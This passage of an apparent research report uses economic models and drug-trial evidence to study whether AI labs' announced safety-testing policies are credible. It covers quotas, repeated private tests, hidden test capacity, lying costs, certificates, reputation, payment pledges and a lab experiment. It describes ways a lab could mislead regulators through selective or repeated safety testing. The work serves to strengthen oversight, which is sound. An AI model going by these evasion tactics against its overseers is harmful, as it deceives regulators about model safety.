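This result is fragile because it depends on the lab being exactly indifferent to swaps. Suppose instead that the lab earns $100 million when a safe model is accepted and $150 million when an unsafe but more capable one is accepted. Each swap then earns the lab an extra $50 million. As with the used-car seller, no informative policy is credible, so the receiver rejects everything. This case is plausible because customers pay for some of the skills that make a model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software.

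Clearing an unsafe model may also cost the lab money through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. If the expected cost is more than $50 million, a swap loses money and the full-commitment policy is credible again, though that policy still clears 300 unsafe models. Without published totals, the lab would clear an unsafe model unless the expected cost exceeded $150 million. The threshold is lower with published totals because the lab must give up a safe model's acceptance for each extra unsafe model it clears.

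### Totals from a handful of models

All this assumes that the receiver knows the totals and can learn something from them, which is hard when a lab releases only a few models. Under the 60% policy, a lab would clear three models in a row 22% of the time, and the probability of an unbroken run falls below 5% only at six models. The receiver would also have to know how many models the lab had tested and held back, but labs usually publish a system card only when they release a model. Even a long run of clearances might have an innocent explanation, such as an improvement in the lab's models.

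Lin and Liu's main model avoids these problems by assuming a very large population. They also study a finite version, in which the sender draws a fixed number of cases at random and must use each message a set number of times. As the number of cases grows, the results approach those of the main model if the sender would strictly lose from any swap and the receiver strictly prefers its response to each message.

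With few cases, a quota can force a lab to clear too many unsafe models. Suppose a lab, like the school, would rather have a safe model accepted than an unsafe one, and must clear exactly three models out of five. It clears safe ones first, but about one time in six none of the five is safe, so all three it clears are unsafe. On average, a cleared model is slightly less than 49% likely to be safe, so a receiver that requires 50% rejects it. The lab would have to lower its quota to two out of five. Its cleared models would then be about 65% likely to be safe, but only 40% of its models would be accepted.

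A receiver could instead keep count over many years. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, studies a sender that reports on a new state in every period and never sees what the receiver does. The receiver divides time into long blocks and decides in advance how often it will take each action within a block. In the running example, it might accept exactly 60 models out of every 100. It follows the lab's verdicts until it uses up one of its quotas, then takes the other action for the rest of the block. A lab that clears everything gets its first 60 models accepted and its last 40 rejected. Following its policy would also have got 60 models accepted, so it gains nothing by lying. Jain proves that if both parties are patient enough, a sender with a state-independent payoff can come as close as it likes to its full-commitment payoff.

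The proof requires the receiver to tolerate small losses. To fill the quota near the end of a block, the receiver sometimes has to accept a model it thinks is probably unsafe. Jain allows this because it happens in only a small fraction of periods. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) require every choice to be exactly optimal and hold the players' patience fixed. They found that repetition then does not help a sender with a state-independent payoff. Even under Jain's more favorable assumptions, a lab that released ten major models a year would need a decade to complete one block of 100.

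The order of messages can reveal some swaps that the total count of each message does not. If successive states are related, as the safety of successive versions of a model may be, a sequence of messages that would be rare under the announced policy is a warning sign. Jain gives an example in which the receiver checks pairs of consecutive messages and so deters a swap that would leave the totals unchanged. If each state is independent of the last, checking the order does not help.

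### Repeating a test in private

A lab can also mislead without misreporting any result. Earlier, a lab with the policy "Clear every safe model, and one unsafe model in ten" had cleared models that were 81% likely to be safe. Suppose a test produces those rates, but the lab privately runs it several times on each model and reports a pass if there was at least one. If the runs are independent, the odds change quickly:

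| Runs per model | Unsafe models with at least one pass, out of 700 | Probability that a cleared model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 81% |
| 2 | 133 | 69% |
| 5 | 287 | 51% |
| 6 | 328 | 48% |
| 10 | 456 | 40% |

With six or more runs, a receiver that knew about the repeats would reject every cleared model, although each published pass is genuine.

A receiver who suspects repeated testing can allow for it, and the sender can compensate by choosing a stricter test. Arieli and Stewart give the example of a new product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A customer adopts it only if it is at least 75% likely to be good, and does not know how many tests the seller can run. In one version, half of all sellers can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on. Each seller repeats the same test as often as it can and shows the customer one pass if it gets any.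 Each run always passes a good product and has a one-in-five chance of passing a bad one.

Because of the repeats, the seller can report a pass for one in three bad products. A reported pass therefore means that the product is exactly 75% likely to be good, rather than the 83% it would imply at face value, and the customer adopts it. With full commitment, the seller would instead run a laxer test once. That test would also pass a third of bad products, so the seller does equally well in both cases.

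This works only if the seller can always run at least one test. If the lab in the running example could not test one in ten of its 1,000 models, it would have nothing to report on those 100. The receiver would have to reject models without a report, because otherwise the lab would stay silent about every model that had failed. It would therefore reject 30 safe models that the lab could not test, and the lab could get at most 540 models accepted instead of 600. Arieli and Stewart show that a sender with a state-independent payoff keeps its full-commitment payoff only if, in every state, the best policy already leads to the sender's least favorite action at least as often as the sender is unable to test. In the running example, the best policy never leads to rejection of a safe model, so even a small chance of having no test reduces the number of models the lab can get accepted.

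### Why hidden capacity matters

In Dai and colleagues' model of selective disclosure, the sender publishes the result of its public test before it learns how many private tests it can run, and the receiver never observes that number. The sender can design each private test based on earlier results.

In their main example the receiver chooses among actions 0, 2 and 3, and the sender's payoff is the number chosen. For an AI regulator, 0 could mean refusing a model, 2 approving it with restrictions and 3 approving it fully. The regulator refuses if the model is less than 1/3 likely to be safe, approves fully if it is more than 2/3 likely, and otherwise approves with restrictions. (Ties go the lab's way.)

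Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 models are safe. With full commitment, the lab's best public test fails 100 unsafe models and passes the other 900. Exactly 1/3 of the models that pass are safe, so the regulator approves them with restrictions, and the lab's total payoff is 1,800.

Suppose the lab can run a private test that reveals for certain whether a model is safe. It tests all 900 models and publishes the results only for the 300 safe ones, which then get full approval. If the regulator suspects nothing, the other 600 still get restricted approval, and the lab's payoff rises to 2,100. But a regulator that knows the lab has such a test, and expects the lab to use it this way, treats silence as proof that a model is unsafe. It refuses those 600, and the lab's payoff falls to 900, half of what it would get under full commitment.

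Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if the sender would do better by revealing some state that the receiver still considers possible. In this example, every belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible, because the lab could win full approval by proving a model safe. At 2/3 or above, it already has full approval. In the running example, by contrast, the lab's best policy leaves the receiver at a belief of either 0 or 50%. The receiver accepts at 50%, so the lab gains nothing from further proof. Whatever the receiver believes about the lab's ability to test privately, some equilibrium gives the lab its full 600 acceptances. Secret tests of this kind do damage when a partial success leaves the lab with more to gain.

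Extra tests that the lab could hide also lower the lab's payoff only when the regulator is unsure how many the lab could run. If the regulator knows that the lab can run exactly five more tests, the lab can run five designed to reveal nothing and publish all the results. The regulator then knows that the lab has hidden nothing, and takes the public test at face value. Dai and colleagues find that every equilibrium in this case gives the lab its full-commitment payoff, because the lab can get as close as it likes to that payoff by publishing everything.

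This no longer works if the regulator does not know whether a lab can run a private test. Suppose half of all labs can run one such test and half can run none. If the labs that can test prove their safe models safe, 150 of the 900 models get full approval. Only 150 of the remaining 750 (20%) are safe, so the regulator refuses them all. A lab that cannot run a private test cannot show that it is hiding nothing, because it looks the same as a lab that has hidden a bad result. Dai and colleagues prove that with these odds no equilibrium gives the sender its full-commitment payoff.

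The general proof compares labs with different capacities. A lab with one more test than another can copy the other lab's strategy and use the spare test to prove its safe models safe. In the example, this gains at least 0.3 per model, because the payoff from the 30% that are safe rises from 2 to 3. If the new strategy also leaves safe models with restricted approval, a lab with one more test can improve on it in the same way. But no lab can earn more than 3 per model, so there can be at most ten such improvements. When the receiver considers many capacities about equally likely, labs with most of those capacities cannot be following the strategy that full commitment would require, so the average payoff falls short of the full-commitment payoff.

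The shortfall is small if the regulator is nearly certain of the lab's capacity. If there is no limit to the number of tests the lab might have, there is also an equilibrium in which the lab reveals everything in its public test, because the regulator would assume the worst about anything that test left open. In the example, the lab would get 900 and the regulator would make no mistakes. A lab's inability to prove that it has hidden nothing can therefore help the public, if the public responds with suspicion.

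Arieli and Stewart's main theorem seems to contradict this. The lab's payoff in the three-action example is state-independent, so under the theorem the lab gets the full 1,800 if it can always run at least one test. But the theorem allows the receiver to believe anything after an unexpected disclosure. If the lab unexpectedly produced conclusive proof of safety, the regulator could still believe the model unsafe and refuse it, and this threat would deter the lab from looking for such proof. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to believe conclusive proof. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, their guarantee for state-independent payoffs holds only when every belief the best policy leads to is credible in Dai and colleagues' sense.

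The stricter requirement is more realistic for a regulator that judges each piece of evidence on its merits. However, a regulator could adopt a rule of disregarding any test the lab had not announced in advance, as leading medical journals refuse unregistered trials. Such a rule would work much like the threat in Arieli and Stewart's theorem, if the regulator could keep to it even when an unannounced test produced good evidence.

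AI labs fit the case of hidden capacity well. A lab can rerun an automated test with different prompts, settings or intermediate versions of a model at far lower cost than a drug company can repeat a trial, and outsiders have little idea how often it does. Dai and colleagues' results still hold if each test has a small known cost. Their model also assumes that the sender cannot fabricate results. They defend this assumption for drug companies by arguing that falsifying data is rarer than hiding or delaying it and usually brings harsher penalties. Their examples include Merck, which delayed releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

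### What happened when the law required reports

Drug trials also provide the best evidence on how often organizations leave out results they are required to publish. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post the results there within a year of finishing data collection for the main outcome. Detailed rules that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers and allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day.

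DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%). They had submitted results, on time or late, for 63.8%, which left 1,523 trials with no results. The share reported on time stopped improving in mid-2018.

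Not all of these gaps are attempts to hide bad news, since companies with products to sell have the clearest motive to hide it but do not have the worst record. After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for sponsors outside both industry and the US government. The government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, which suggests that much of the problem is a lack of staff and routine. But once a trial was overdue, industry sponsors were more likely than others to leave it unreported, as one would expect if some companies were withholding results deliberately.

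There was almost no enforcement. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any. The agency had told them in 2018 that its goal was voluntary compliance. According to *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA issued its first public notice of noncompliance only in 2021 and took limited public action afterward.

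In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose results seemed to be missing or incomplete, and again asked for voluntary compliance. It said that results were missing for 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers, and that companies often fail to disclose negative results. DeVito and colleagues' figures imply that 36.2% were missing in 2019. But they and the FDA selected trials by different criteria, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement.

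Registering trials in advance is supposed to prevent hidden testing by giving outsiders a list to check results against, but sponsors often neglect this too. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached their main completion date between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted summary results in a registry for 46%, though the law may not have covered them all.

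Even when trial results are published, they may not match the registry. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared registry entries with journal articles for late-stage trials published in high-impact journals in 2016 and 2017. In 74% of cases, they found at least one discrepancy between the two sets of results, which could be trivial or serious. They could find these discrepancies only because each trial had left two public records.

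DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 missing reports because the sponsors had already put the trials on a public list. An AI lab could do the equivalent by publishing, before testing begins, which tests it will run, on which versions of the model, with what settings and how many times. Outsiders could then see which results were missing, but they would still need a way to learn about unlisted tests, such as an outside evaluator with access to the lab's records. If a lab publishes only a general description of its testing, readers of the system card cannot see that a result has been left out.

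## Theory: what can stand in for commitment

In the cases so far, the announced policy has bound the lab either by chance or because the lab had nothing to gain from secretly departing from it. A lab may also keep to its policy because breaking it would lead to fines, require effort to falsify a report, make customers stop listening, or forfeit money the lab pledged in advance. Evidence that a lab cannot fake instead limits what the lab can report.

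### When a penalty is large enough

Suppose a lab's policy forbids it to clear a certain unsafe model, and clearing the model anyway would earn it a gain of G. With probability p someone discovers the departure. The lab then pays a fine F and loses future business worth L. A lab that cares only about money follows its policy if

p × (F + L) ≥ G

With p at 20%, a fine of $50 million and lost business worth $250 million, the expected penalty is $60 million. The lab keeps to its policy whenever it would gain less than $60 million by breaking it.

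How often this happens determines χ. Suppose the gain from wrongly clearing an unsafe model is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million, and the lab learns the amount only after announcing its policy. The expected penalty then exceeds the gain for 60% of unsafe models, so χ for unsafe models is 0.6, just above the 4/7 that the running example requires. The lab can announce that it will clear about 5% of its unsafe models. It clears 20 of the 420 for which the penalty is large enough to make it follow that policy, and all of the other 280. The receiver accepts these 300 along with the 300 safe ones. If the chance of discovery rose to one in three, the expected penalty would be $100 million and the policy would always bind. If the chance fell to 19%, χ would fall to 0.57, and a receiver that accepts either every cleared model or none would have to reject them all.

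Since p multiplies everything else, no fine deters a departure that nobody can detect. If p is 1%, the fine and the lost business together must be at least 100 times the gain to deter the lab. A fine capped by statute does not grow with the value of a launch, and the threat of lost business does little to deter a lab that is short of money and may not survive the year. The investigator must also establish what the policy required, not just that a model was unsafe. In the example, the policy allows the lab to clear some unsafe models, so a penalty on every unsafe release would also punish releases that followed the policy.

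### Costs that grow with the size of the lie

A flat fine is the same for a slight exaggeration as for an outright falsehood. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studies a sender that reports a number and bears a cost that rises faster and faster as the report moves away from the truth. The cost might come from random audits, the work of falsifying the figures, or a dislike of lying.

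Nearly every sender in this model exaggerates, and the receiver is not fooled. Imagine that labs score their AI systems for safety from 0 to 100 and that readers expect scores to be about ten points too high. If a lab's system deserved a 60 and the lab reported 60, readers would take it to mean 50, so the lab reports 70. Near the top of the scale there is no room to exaggerate, so the safest systems all get the highest scores and readers cannot tell them apart. The more a lab loses by lying, the closer reports come to the truth and the fewer systems are grouped together at the top.

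Kartik measures a lie against the facts, so a lab that faithfully followed a policy of clearing 3/7 of its unsafe models would be lying about each one it cleared. In Guo and Shmaya's *Costly miscalibration* (2021), the sender instead reports a probability, and its penalty depends on the gap between that probability and how often the claim turns out to be true. The property website Redfin, for instance, labels a home "hot" if it has at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks of its debut. Outsiders cannot see the algorithm, but they can check how often hot homes get accepted offers. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, and found that only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

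The choice of standard matters most when the penalty is large. Kartik's lab, penalized for wrong verdicts, would then report truthfully and get 300 of its 1,000 models accepted. Guo and Shmaya's lab, penalized for misstated error rates, would say openly that a cleared model is 50% likely to be safe and get 600 accepted. The public therefore does better under the first penalty in the running example.

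Guo and Shmaya find that when miscalibration carries only a small penalty, customers act on a favorable report only some of the time, which reduces the seller's temptation to overuse it. If there are more than two states, the seller may also make more extreme claims than it would under full commitment, because misusing an extreme claim produces a bigger discrepancy. They give the example of Airbnb's "superhosts", who must cancel no more than one booking in 100. A guest who suffers a cancellation and hears of another recent one has good reason to doubt the label. A lab that claimed that fewer than one jailbreak attempt in 1,000 succeeds would take a similar risk, which it could avoid by just calling its model "robust".

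All this requires many claims of the same kind, each with an observable outcome. Anyone could check the Redfin homes after two weeks. If a system card gives a verdict without a probability, readers have no stated figure to compare with the outcomes.

In Eilat and Neeman's (2023) *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, messages do not need a literal meaning. The cost of deception is proportional to the difference between the belief a message produces and the belief the sender's policy should have produced, so a lie that nobody believes has no cost. In the running example, suppose "cleared" means a 50% chance of safety and "not cleared" means none. If the lab clears a model that should have failed, it gains one acceptance and incurs a cost of α × 0.5, where α is the cost per unit of difference in belief. If α is at least 2, the lab has no reason to cheat and gets its full commitment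 payoff.

If α is lower, the lab can tighten its policy so that "cleared" is stronger evidence that a model is safe. A false clearance then misleads readers more and hurts the lab more. The table applies the paper's formula to the 1,000 models. When several policies are equally good for the lab, the table shows the one that is best for the receiver.

| Cost of deception (α) | Chance that a cleared model is safe | Models accepted | Correct decisions by the receiver |
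|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 50% | 600 | 700 |
| 1.6 | 62.5% | 480 | 820 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 375 | 925 |
| 1 | 100% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 150 | 700 |

Lowering the cost of deception helps the receiver until α reaches 1. Below that, if the receiver accepted every cleared model, even complete honesty would not raise the cost of a false clearance enough to deter it. The receiver therefore has to reject some cleared models, which it will do only if it is indifferent between accepting and rejecting them. So "cleared" again means 50%, and at α = 0.5 the receiver accepts a quarter of the 600 cleared models. Eilat and Neeman also describe cases in which a lower cost of deception always makes reports vaguer and hurts both sides. One is a two-state problem in which each further increase in the receiver's confidence is worth more to the sender than the last.

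The sender's payoff falls gradually here, without the sudden collapses that Lipnowski and his coauthors found. Eilat and Neeman explain that the receiver's response affects how much the sender gains by deceiving it. This is also true in the earlier example if the lab has to pay the fine for a false report whether or not the receiver accepts the model. With a 19% chance of discovery, the lab could promise complete truthfulness and the receiver could accept 399 of every 400 cleared models, which would lower the temptation to lie just enough to bring χ back to 4/7. With a 10% chance, the receiver would accept a little over half of them. A market can behave this way if some customers buy and others don't. A regulator would find this harder because it would have to refuse some models at random.

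Eilat and Neeman interpret the penalty in their model as the discomfort of a conscientious sender. To impose a similar penalty on a company, a court would have to establish what the company should have reported and how far it misled its readers.

In *Costly miscalibration*, the receiver never sees how the sender produces its reports. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages*, Nguyen and Tan (2019) consider a sender that designs its test in public but sees the result in private, and can misreport it at a cost that depends on the result. They give conditions under which the sender does best by choosing a test whose result it will report truthfully, though that test may be lax.

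### Evidence the lab cannot fake

If a lab can make certain claims only when they are true, it may reveal bad news because silence looks worse. Suppose that safety scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100 are equally common, and that each lab can either prove its score or say nothing. If every lab stayed silent, readers would assume the average score of 55, so labs with 60 or more would publish. The average among the rest would then be 30, so labs with 40 or 50 would publish too. Labs with 30 would follow, then those with 20, until only labs with 10 stayed silent and readers could infer their score. Economists call this unraveling, and *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) traces the argument to several papers from around 1980, including ones by Grossman and Milgrom.

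Each step assumes that readers know the lab has a score. A line of research that Escudé traces to a 1985 paper by Dye drops this assumption. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 labs have no score to publish, and readers expect those labs' models to average 55. Labs with scores of 10 to 40 can hide among them. Readers then expect the 700 silent labs to average about 46, so a lab with 50 still gains by publishing, but a lab with 40 does not. Unraveling stops there, and 200 bad results stay hidden. Selective reporting of tests works for the same reason. Publishing can also have other drawbacks, which give a lab with a mediocre score another excuse for silence.

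In these models the sender's information is given. In the final version of the same paper, Escudé (2026) lets the sender secretly choose how much to find out, but limits what it can claim about its findings. In the main example, a quarter of cases are good. The sender earns 1 if the receiver thinks a case is between 40% and 80% likely to be good, 3 if the receiver thinks it is at least 80% likely, and nothing otherwise. For an AI lab, the payoffs of 1 and 3 could represent the values of a restricted approval and a full one.

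With full commitment, the sender would pick out a group of cases that are exactly 80% likely to be good. But suppose it can prove only that a case is at least 50% likely to be good. If the receiver took this proof to mean 80%, the sender would secretly switch to a laxer test that more cases would pass. It could keep loosening the test until the true figure was 50%, so the receiver assumes 50% from the start. The sender's success therefore depends on which claims it can prove, as the table shows for 1,000 cases.

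| What the sender can prove | Cases it proves this for | Chance that such a case is good | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 0 |
| At least 50% likely to be good | 500 | 50% | 500 |
| At least 50%, or at least 90% | 278 (at 90%) | 90% | 833 |
| At least 80% | 313 | 80% | 938 (full commitment) |
| Certain to be good | 250 | 100% | 750 |

Adding the 90% claim raises the sender's payoff by two thirds, and being able to prove exactly the right claim gives the sender the same payoff as commitment. Escudé concludes that more verifiable claims act like more commitment power. But the receiver is best off in the last row, where only conclusive proof counts, so the sender finds out everything and reveals it.

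In the running example, this suggests that an outside certificate could replace the lab's own policy, and that whoever sets the certificate's standard decides how lax the lab can be. The lab would get as many acceptances as under full commitment if the certificate meant "at least 50% likely to be safe", but only half as many if it meant "certain to be safe".

A certificate for 40% would be useless, because the receiver would still reject the model. Escudé's result requires that the sender be able to "prove news better than the prior". This means that at least one claim, even when the receiver reads it as skeptically as possible, must give the sender a higher payoff than no information would. Without such a claim, the sender can do no better than to learn and reveal nothing. In that case, being able to prove more can even hurt the sender, because the receiver stops believing that it has nothing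 to report. Escudé also assumes that what a sender can prove depends on everything it has learned. A lab that showed a certifier only its favorable tests could obtain certificates for models it knew to be worse.

### A reputation worth keeping

*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) models one source of the lost business in the deterrence condition. A sender faces a new receiver in every period and has no source of commitment except its wish to be believed later. After each period, everyone sees a review of the true state. If the review contradicts the sender's report, receivers ignore the sender for a while.

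Best and Quigley show that, outside special cases, a patient sender does as well this way as with full commitment only if the reviews are always right and the best policy involves no randomizing. In the running example, the lab's best policy does involve randomizing. Receivers have to punish the lab whenever it clears an unsafe model, or it would clear them all. The punishment must be at least as large as the lab's gain from clearing the model, so the lab gains nothing overall from the 300 unsafe models it would like to clear. Its average payoff is no higher than the 300 acceptances per 1,000 models it would get by telling the truth.

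Errors in the reviews lower the value of reputation further, because an honest lab sometimes gets a bad review for a safe model and receivers cannot tell that the review is wrong. If reviews are right 90% of the time, reputation is worth 267 acceptances to the lab. At 75% it is worth 200, and at 50% it is worth nothing.

One of two remedies that Best and Quigley suggest is a coin under a cup. The sender, here the lab, looks at the coin before reporting, and the receiver lifts the cup afterward. A policy such as "clear an unsafe model only if the coin came up heads" then looks random beforehand but can be checked later. If reviews are always right and the coin has the appropriate odds, the lab gets the same payoff as if it could fully commit. A fixed test could serve as the coin. If 3/7 of unsafe models pass it and the lab later publishes each result, outsiders can distinguish an unsafe model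 that passed from one that the lab cleared even though it failed.

The other remedy is to show receivers less. A rating agency could collect reviews over a long period, check whether too many were bad, and publish only an overall rating of "good" or "bad". Receivers would not know when the next check was due. The lab could then clear some unsafe models without immediate punishment, as long as it stayed within its limit over the whole period. Its payoff would come close to that of full commitment. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, extends this result to records that give coarse summary statistics. Such records can support any equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, without punishments that lower payoffs.

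There is some evidence that summaries help. In 2002 a US financial industry body made brokerages disclose the overall distribution of their stock recommendations. Best and Quigley cite studies finding that the share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and that prices began to respond more strongly to them.

Reputation can substitute for commitment more fully if receivers think the sender might be sincere. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), receivers think the sender might always follow a fixed policy, which may be less than fully honest. An opportunistic sender can imitate this policy. It gets nearly its full commitment payoff if it is patient enough and the policy is close to the best one under full commitment.

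The sender's reputation, which is the probability receivers assign to the sincere type, works like a χ that changes with experience. Suppose receivers are 90% sure that a lab is sincere, and they believe a sincere lab clears 30% of its unsafe models while an opportunistic lab clears everything. They then expect the lab to clear 37% of its unsafe models. That is below the limit of 3/7, so they accept the models it clears. If one of these proves unsafe, their confidence that the lab is sincere drops to 73%. If an opportunistic lab still cleared every unsafe model, they would now expect the lab to clear 49% of them, which is above the limit, and they would stop accepting.

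Mathevet and colleagues find that a sender with a very good reputation lies whenever it benefits from lying, and receivers believe it anyway. They mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a possible real case. A sender with a lower reputation mixes honest and dishonest reports, usually lying less often when its reputation is worse. However patient it is, a sender does poorly if it imitates a policy too close to the full-commitment ideal, unless its reputation is already extremely high.

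In these theoretical models, receivers learn the true state after every period, or at least get a review that is usually right. They need this most for unsafe AI models, because honest and dishonest labs both clear the safe ones. A catastrophe would reveal that an AI model was unsafe, but most unsafe models may never cause one. If 1% of them did, a lab could release 50 unsafe models and still have a 61% chance of no catastrophe. A reader who thought a cleared model was 50% likely to be safe would raise that only to 50.25% after it had been in use without a catastrophe.

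With such weak feedback, the punishment has to be very long. An honest lab in the running example wins acceptance for 30% of its models, so it loses an average of 0.3 acceptances for each model on which receivers ignore it. To cancel the gain from one false clearance, receivers would have to ignore the lab for its next four models if every false clearance came to light, 17 if one in five did, and 334 if one in 100 did. At five models a year, 334 models would take 67 years, and even that would be enough only if the lab valued distant profits as much as present ones.

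Smaller failures, such as successful jailbreaks, are more common and give readers more evidence, but a model that rarely fails in these ways can still be capable of something much worse. Receivers could also record whether a lab ran the tests and applied the safeguards it had promised. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a similar record, in which a player announces what it intends to do and later observers see only whether it has kept its word in the past. An inspector could compile such a record for a lab without waiting for a disaster.

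### Money promised in advance

A shopkeeper who promises a refund for defective goods gives customers reason to believe the goods are sound. Geffner (2026) analyzes such promises in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*. Before the state is known, the sender, the receiver or both commit to payments that depend on the receiver's action and on the true state, which someone verifies later. The money can go to the other party or be destroyed. The sender may report anything.

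If the lab in the running example pledged to forfeit slightly more than an acceptance is worth whenever an accepted model proved unsafe, it would clear only safe models. The receiver would accept all 300, and the lab would never forfeit anything.

The lab can do better by pledging a lottery. Suppose the pledge applies to each model with probability 4/7. Before reporting, only the lab learns whether the pledge applies. If it does, the lab clears the model only if it is safe; otherwise, it clears every model. The lab thus clears all 300 safe models and 3/7 of the 700 unsafe ones, as under full commitment, and still pays nothing. Geffner proves that private lotteries over payments that are destroyed always let the sender achieve the same best payoff as Bayesian persuasion. The public would prefer the plain pledge, under which it makes no mistakes.

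The outcome also depends on who promises payments and when. If both sides choose their payments at the same time, their total payoff can be lower than in any equilibrium without payments. If the receiver commits first, some equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total payoff, though there may be bad ones too. A regulator that wanted to use such payments would thus have some reason to publish its terms before labs made their offers.

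Geffner assumes that the payments are binding, that someone always verifies the state, and that nobody runs out of money. If an unsafe model were discovered to be unsafe only 1% of the time, the lab would have to pledge 100 times what it stood to gain. For a launch worth $50 million, that is $5 billion, which a lab might not have, especially after a catastrophe. The lab could pledge far less if the payment depended on something an inspector could check within months, such as whether the lab had run every test on a published list. Such a pledge would ensure that the lab ran the tests, but the receiver would still have to judge whether those tests could distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

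## Experiments: how people send and read messages under partial commitment

In the models, senders make full use of whatever credibility they have, and receivers know how far to discount each message. Economists have tested both assumptions on university students playing for small sums. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette and colleagues had subjects announce a disclosure policy and then let them revise it in private. Of these experiments, theirs most closely resembles the situation of a lab with a safety framework.

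### An announced policy and a private revision

The researchers recruited 384 New York University undergraduates, about half as senders and the rest as receivers. Each round began with a random draw from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. A red ball corresponds to a safe model. The prior probability of red is one in three, and a receiver should guess red if it is at least 50% likely.

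A round had three stages.

1. In the commitment stage, the sender used sliders to set how often each color of ball would produce the message "red", the message "blue" or an empty message. The receiver saw these settings, which were the announced policy.
2. In the revision stage, the sender learned the color of the ball and could secretly change the setting for that color.
3. In the guessing stage, the receiver chose a guess for each message that might arrive. With probability χ (the paper writes ρ) the message came from the announced policy, and otherwise from the revision.

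Subjects played 25 rounds with changing partners and learned the true color after each one. Fréchette and colleagues analyzed the last ten rounds, when subjects had some practice.

Each subject took part in one of six treatments. χ was 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and there was no revision stage when χ was 1. In three treatments, senders could lie freely. In the other three, the software blocked false colors, so a sender could hide the color only by sending the empty message.

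The theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects for the two kinds of message. If senders can lie, more commitment should increase the information they send, because it makes them believable. With this urn, that requires a χ of at least 1/2. If senders can only withhold information, more commitment should reduce what they send, because receivers become less suspicious of silence. The two predictions are the same at χ = 1.

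To measure how much information the messages carried, the researchers calculated the correlation between the color of the ball and the guesses of an imaginary receiver who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless to this receiver, and 1 means they always revealed the color.

| χ | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders can only withhold: predicted | Senders can only withhold: observed |
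|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both series move in the predicted direction between the lowest and highest χ, but the verifiable series moves much less than predicted. Its drop from 0.90 to 0.85 is not statistically significant.

Senders also broke their announced policies much as the models assume. At χ = 0.8, when senders could lie, the policies they announced had an average correlation of 0.43. The revisions they made after seeing the ball had a correlation of 0.02, mostly because senders who had promised to report a blue ball as blue now called it red. When senders could only withhold information, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99 because they revealed red balls they had promised to withhold. This supports the assumption that a sender free to ignore its policy will usually act in its own interest,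 but these senders were anonymous and faced no penalty, so the result is weak evidence of how often a lab with a reputation to lose would do the same.

The theory predicts that acceptance collapses abruptly at χ = 1/2. The experiment can't show whether it does, because no treatment had a χ between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Commitment blindness

The biggest surprise came at full commitment, where the sender must follow the announced policy. The sender should then convey the same information whether or not lying is possible, but the observed correlation was 0.34 when lying was possible and 0.77 when it was not. The gap was about as wide when Fréchette and colleagues used receivers' actual guesses, which gave 0.22 and 0.68.

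Part of the shortfall from 0.50 to 0.34 may come from the measure used. A sender who calls 50% of blue balls red scores 0.5, but one who does so for 55% scores zero, because a perfect Bayesian would then always guess blue. A second measure avoids this sudden drop by comparing how likely red seems, on average, after a red draw and after a blue one. At full commitment, the difference was 0.30 when senders could lie, slightly above the predicted 0.25, and 0.69 when they couldn't, so the gap between the two treatments remains.

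Receivers' behavior accounts for only about a third of the gap. Fréchette and colleagues estimated how receivers responded to different policies and then calculated the sender's best replies, which would have produced correlations of 0.60 and 0.75.

They found a better explanation by sorting the senders' strategies at χ = 0.8 into groups. When lying was possible, 46% of the strategies were close to the theoretical optimum. Another 30% were what the researchers call commitment blind, meaning that the sender announced the policy that would be best with no commitment. Here that meant promising to say "red" whatever the color, so receivers knew in advance that they should ignore the message. Only 9% fitted a mild aversion to lying.

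When senders could only withhold information, 33% of the strategies were commitment blind. These senders announced that they would reveal red balls and stay silent about blue ones, which revealed the ball's color every time. The same mistake therefore makes reports more informative when senders can't lie and less informative when they can. A statistical model that combined the typical strategies with random errors reproduced 70% to 80% of the gap at full commitment.

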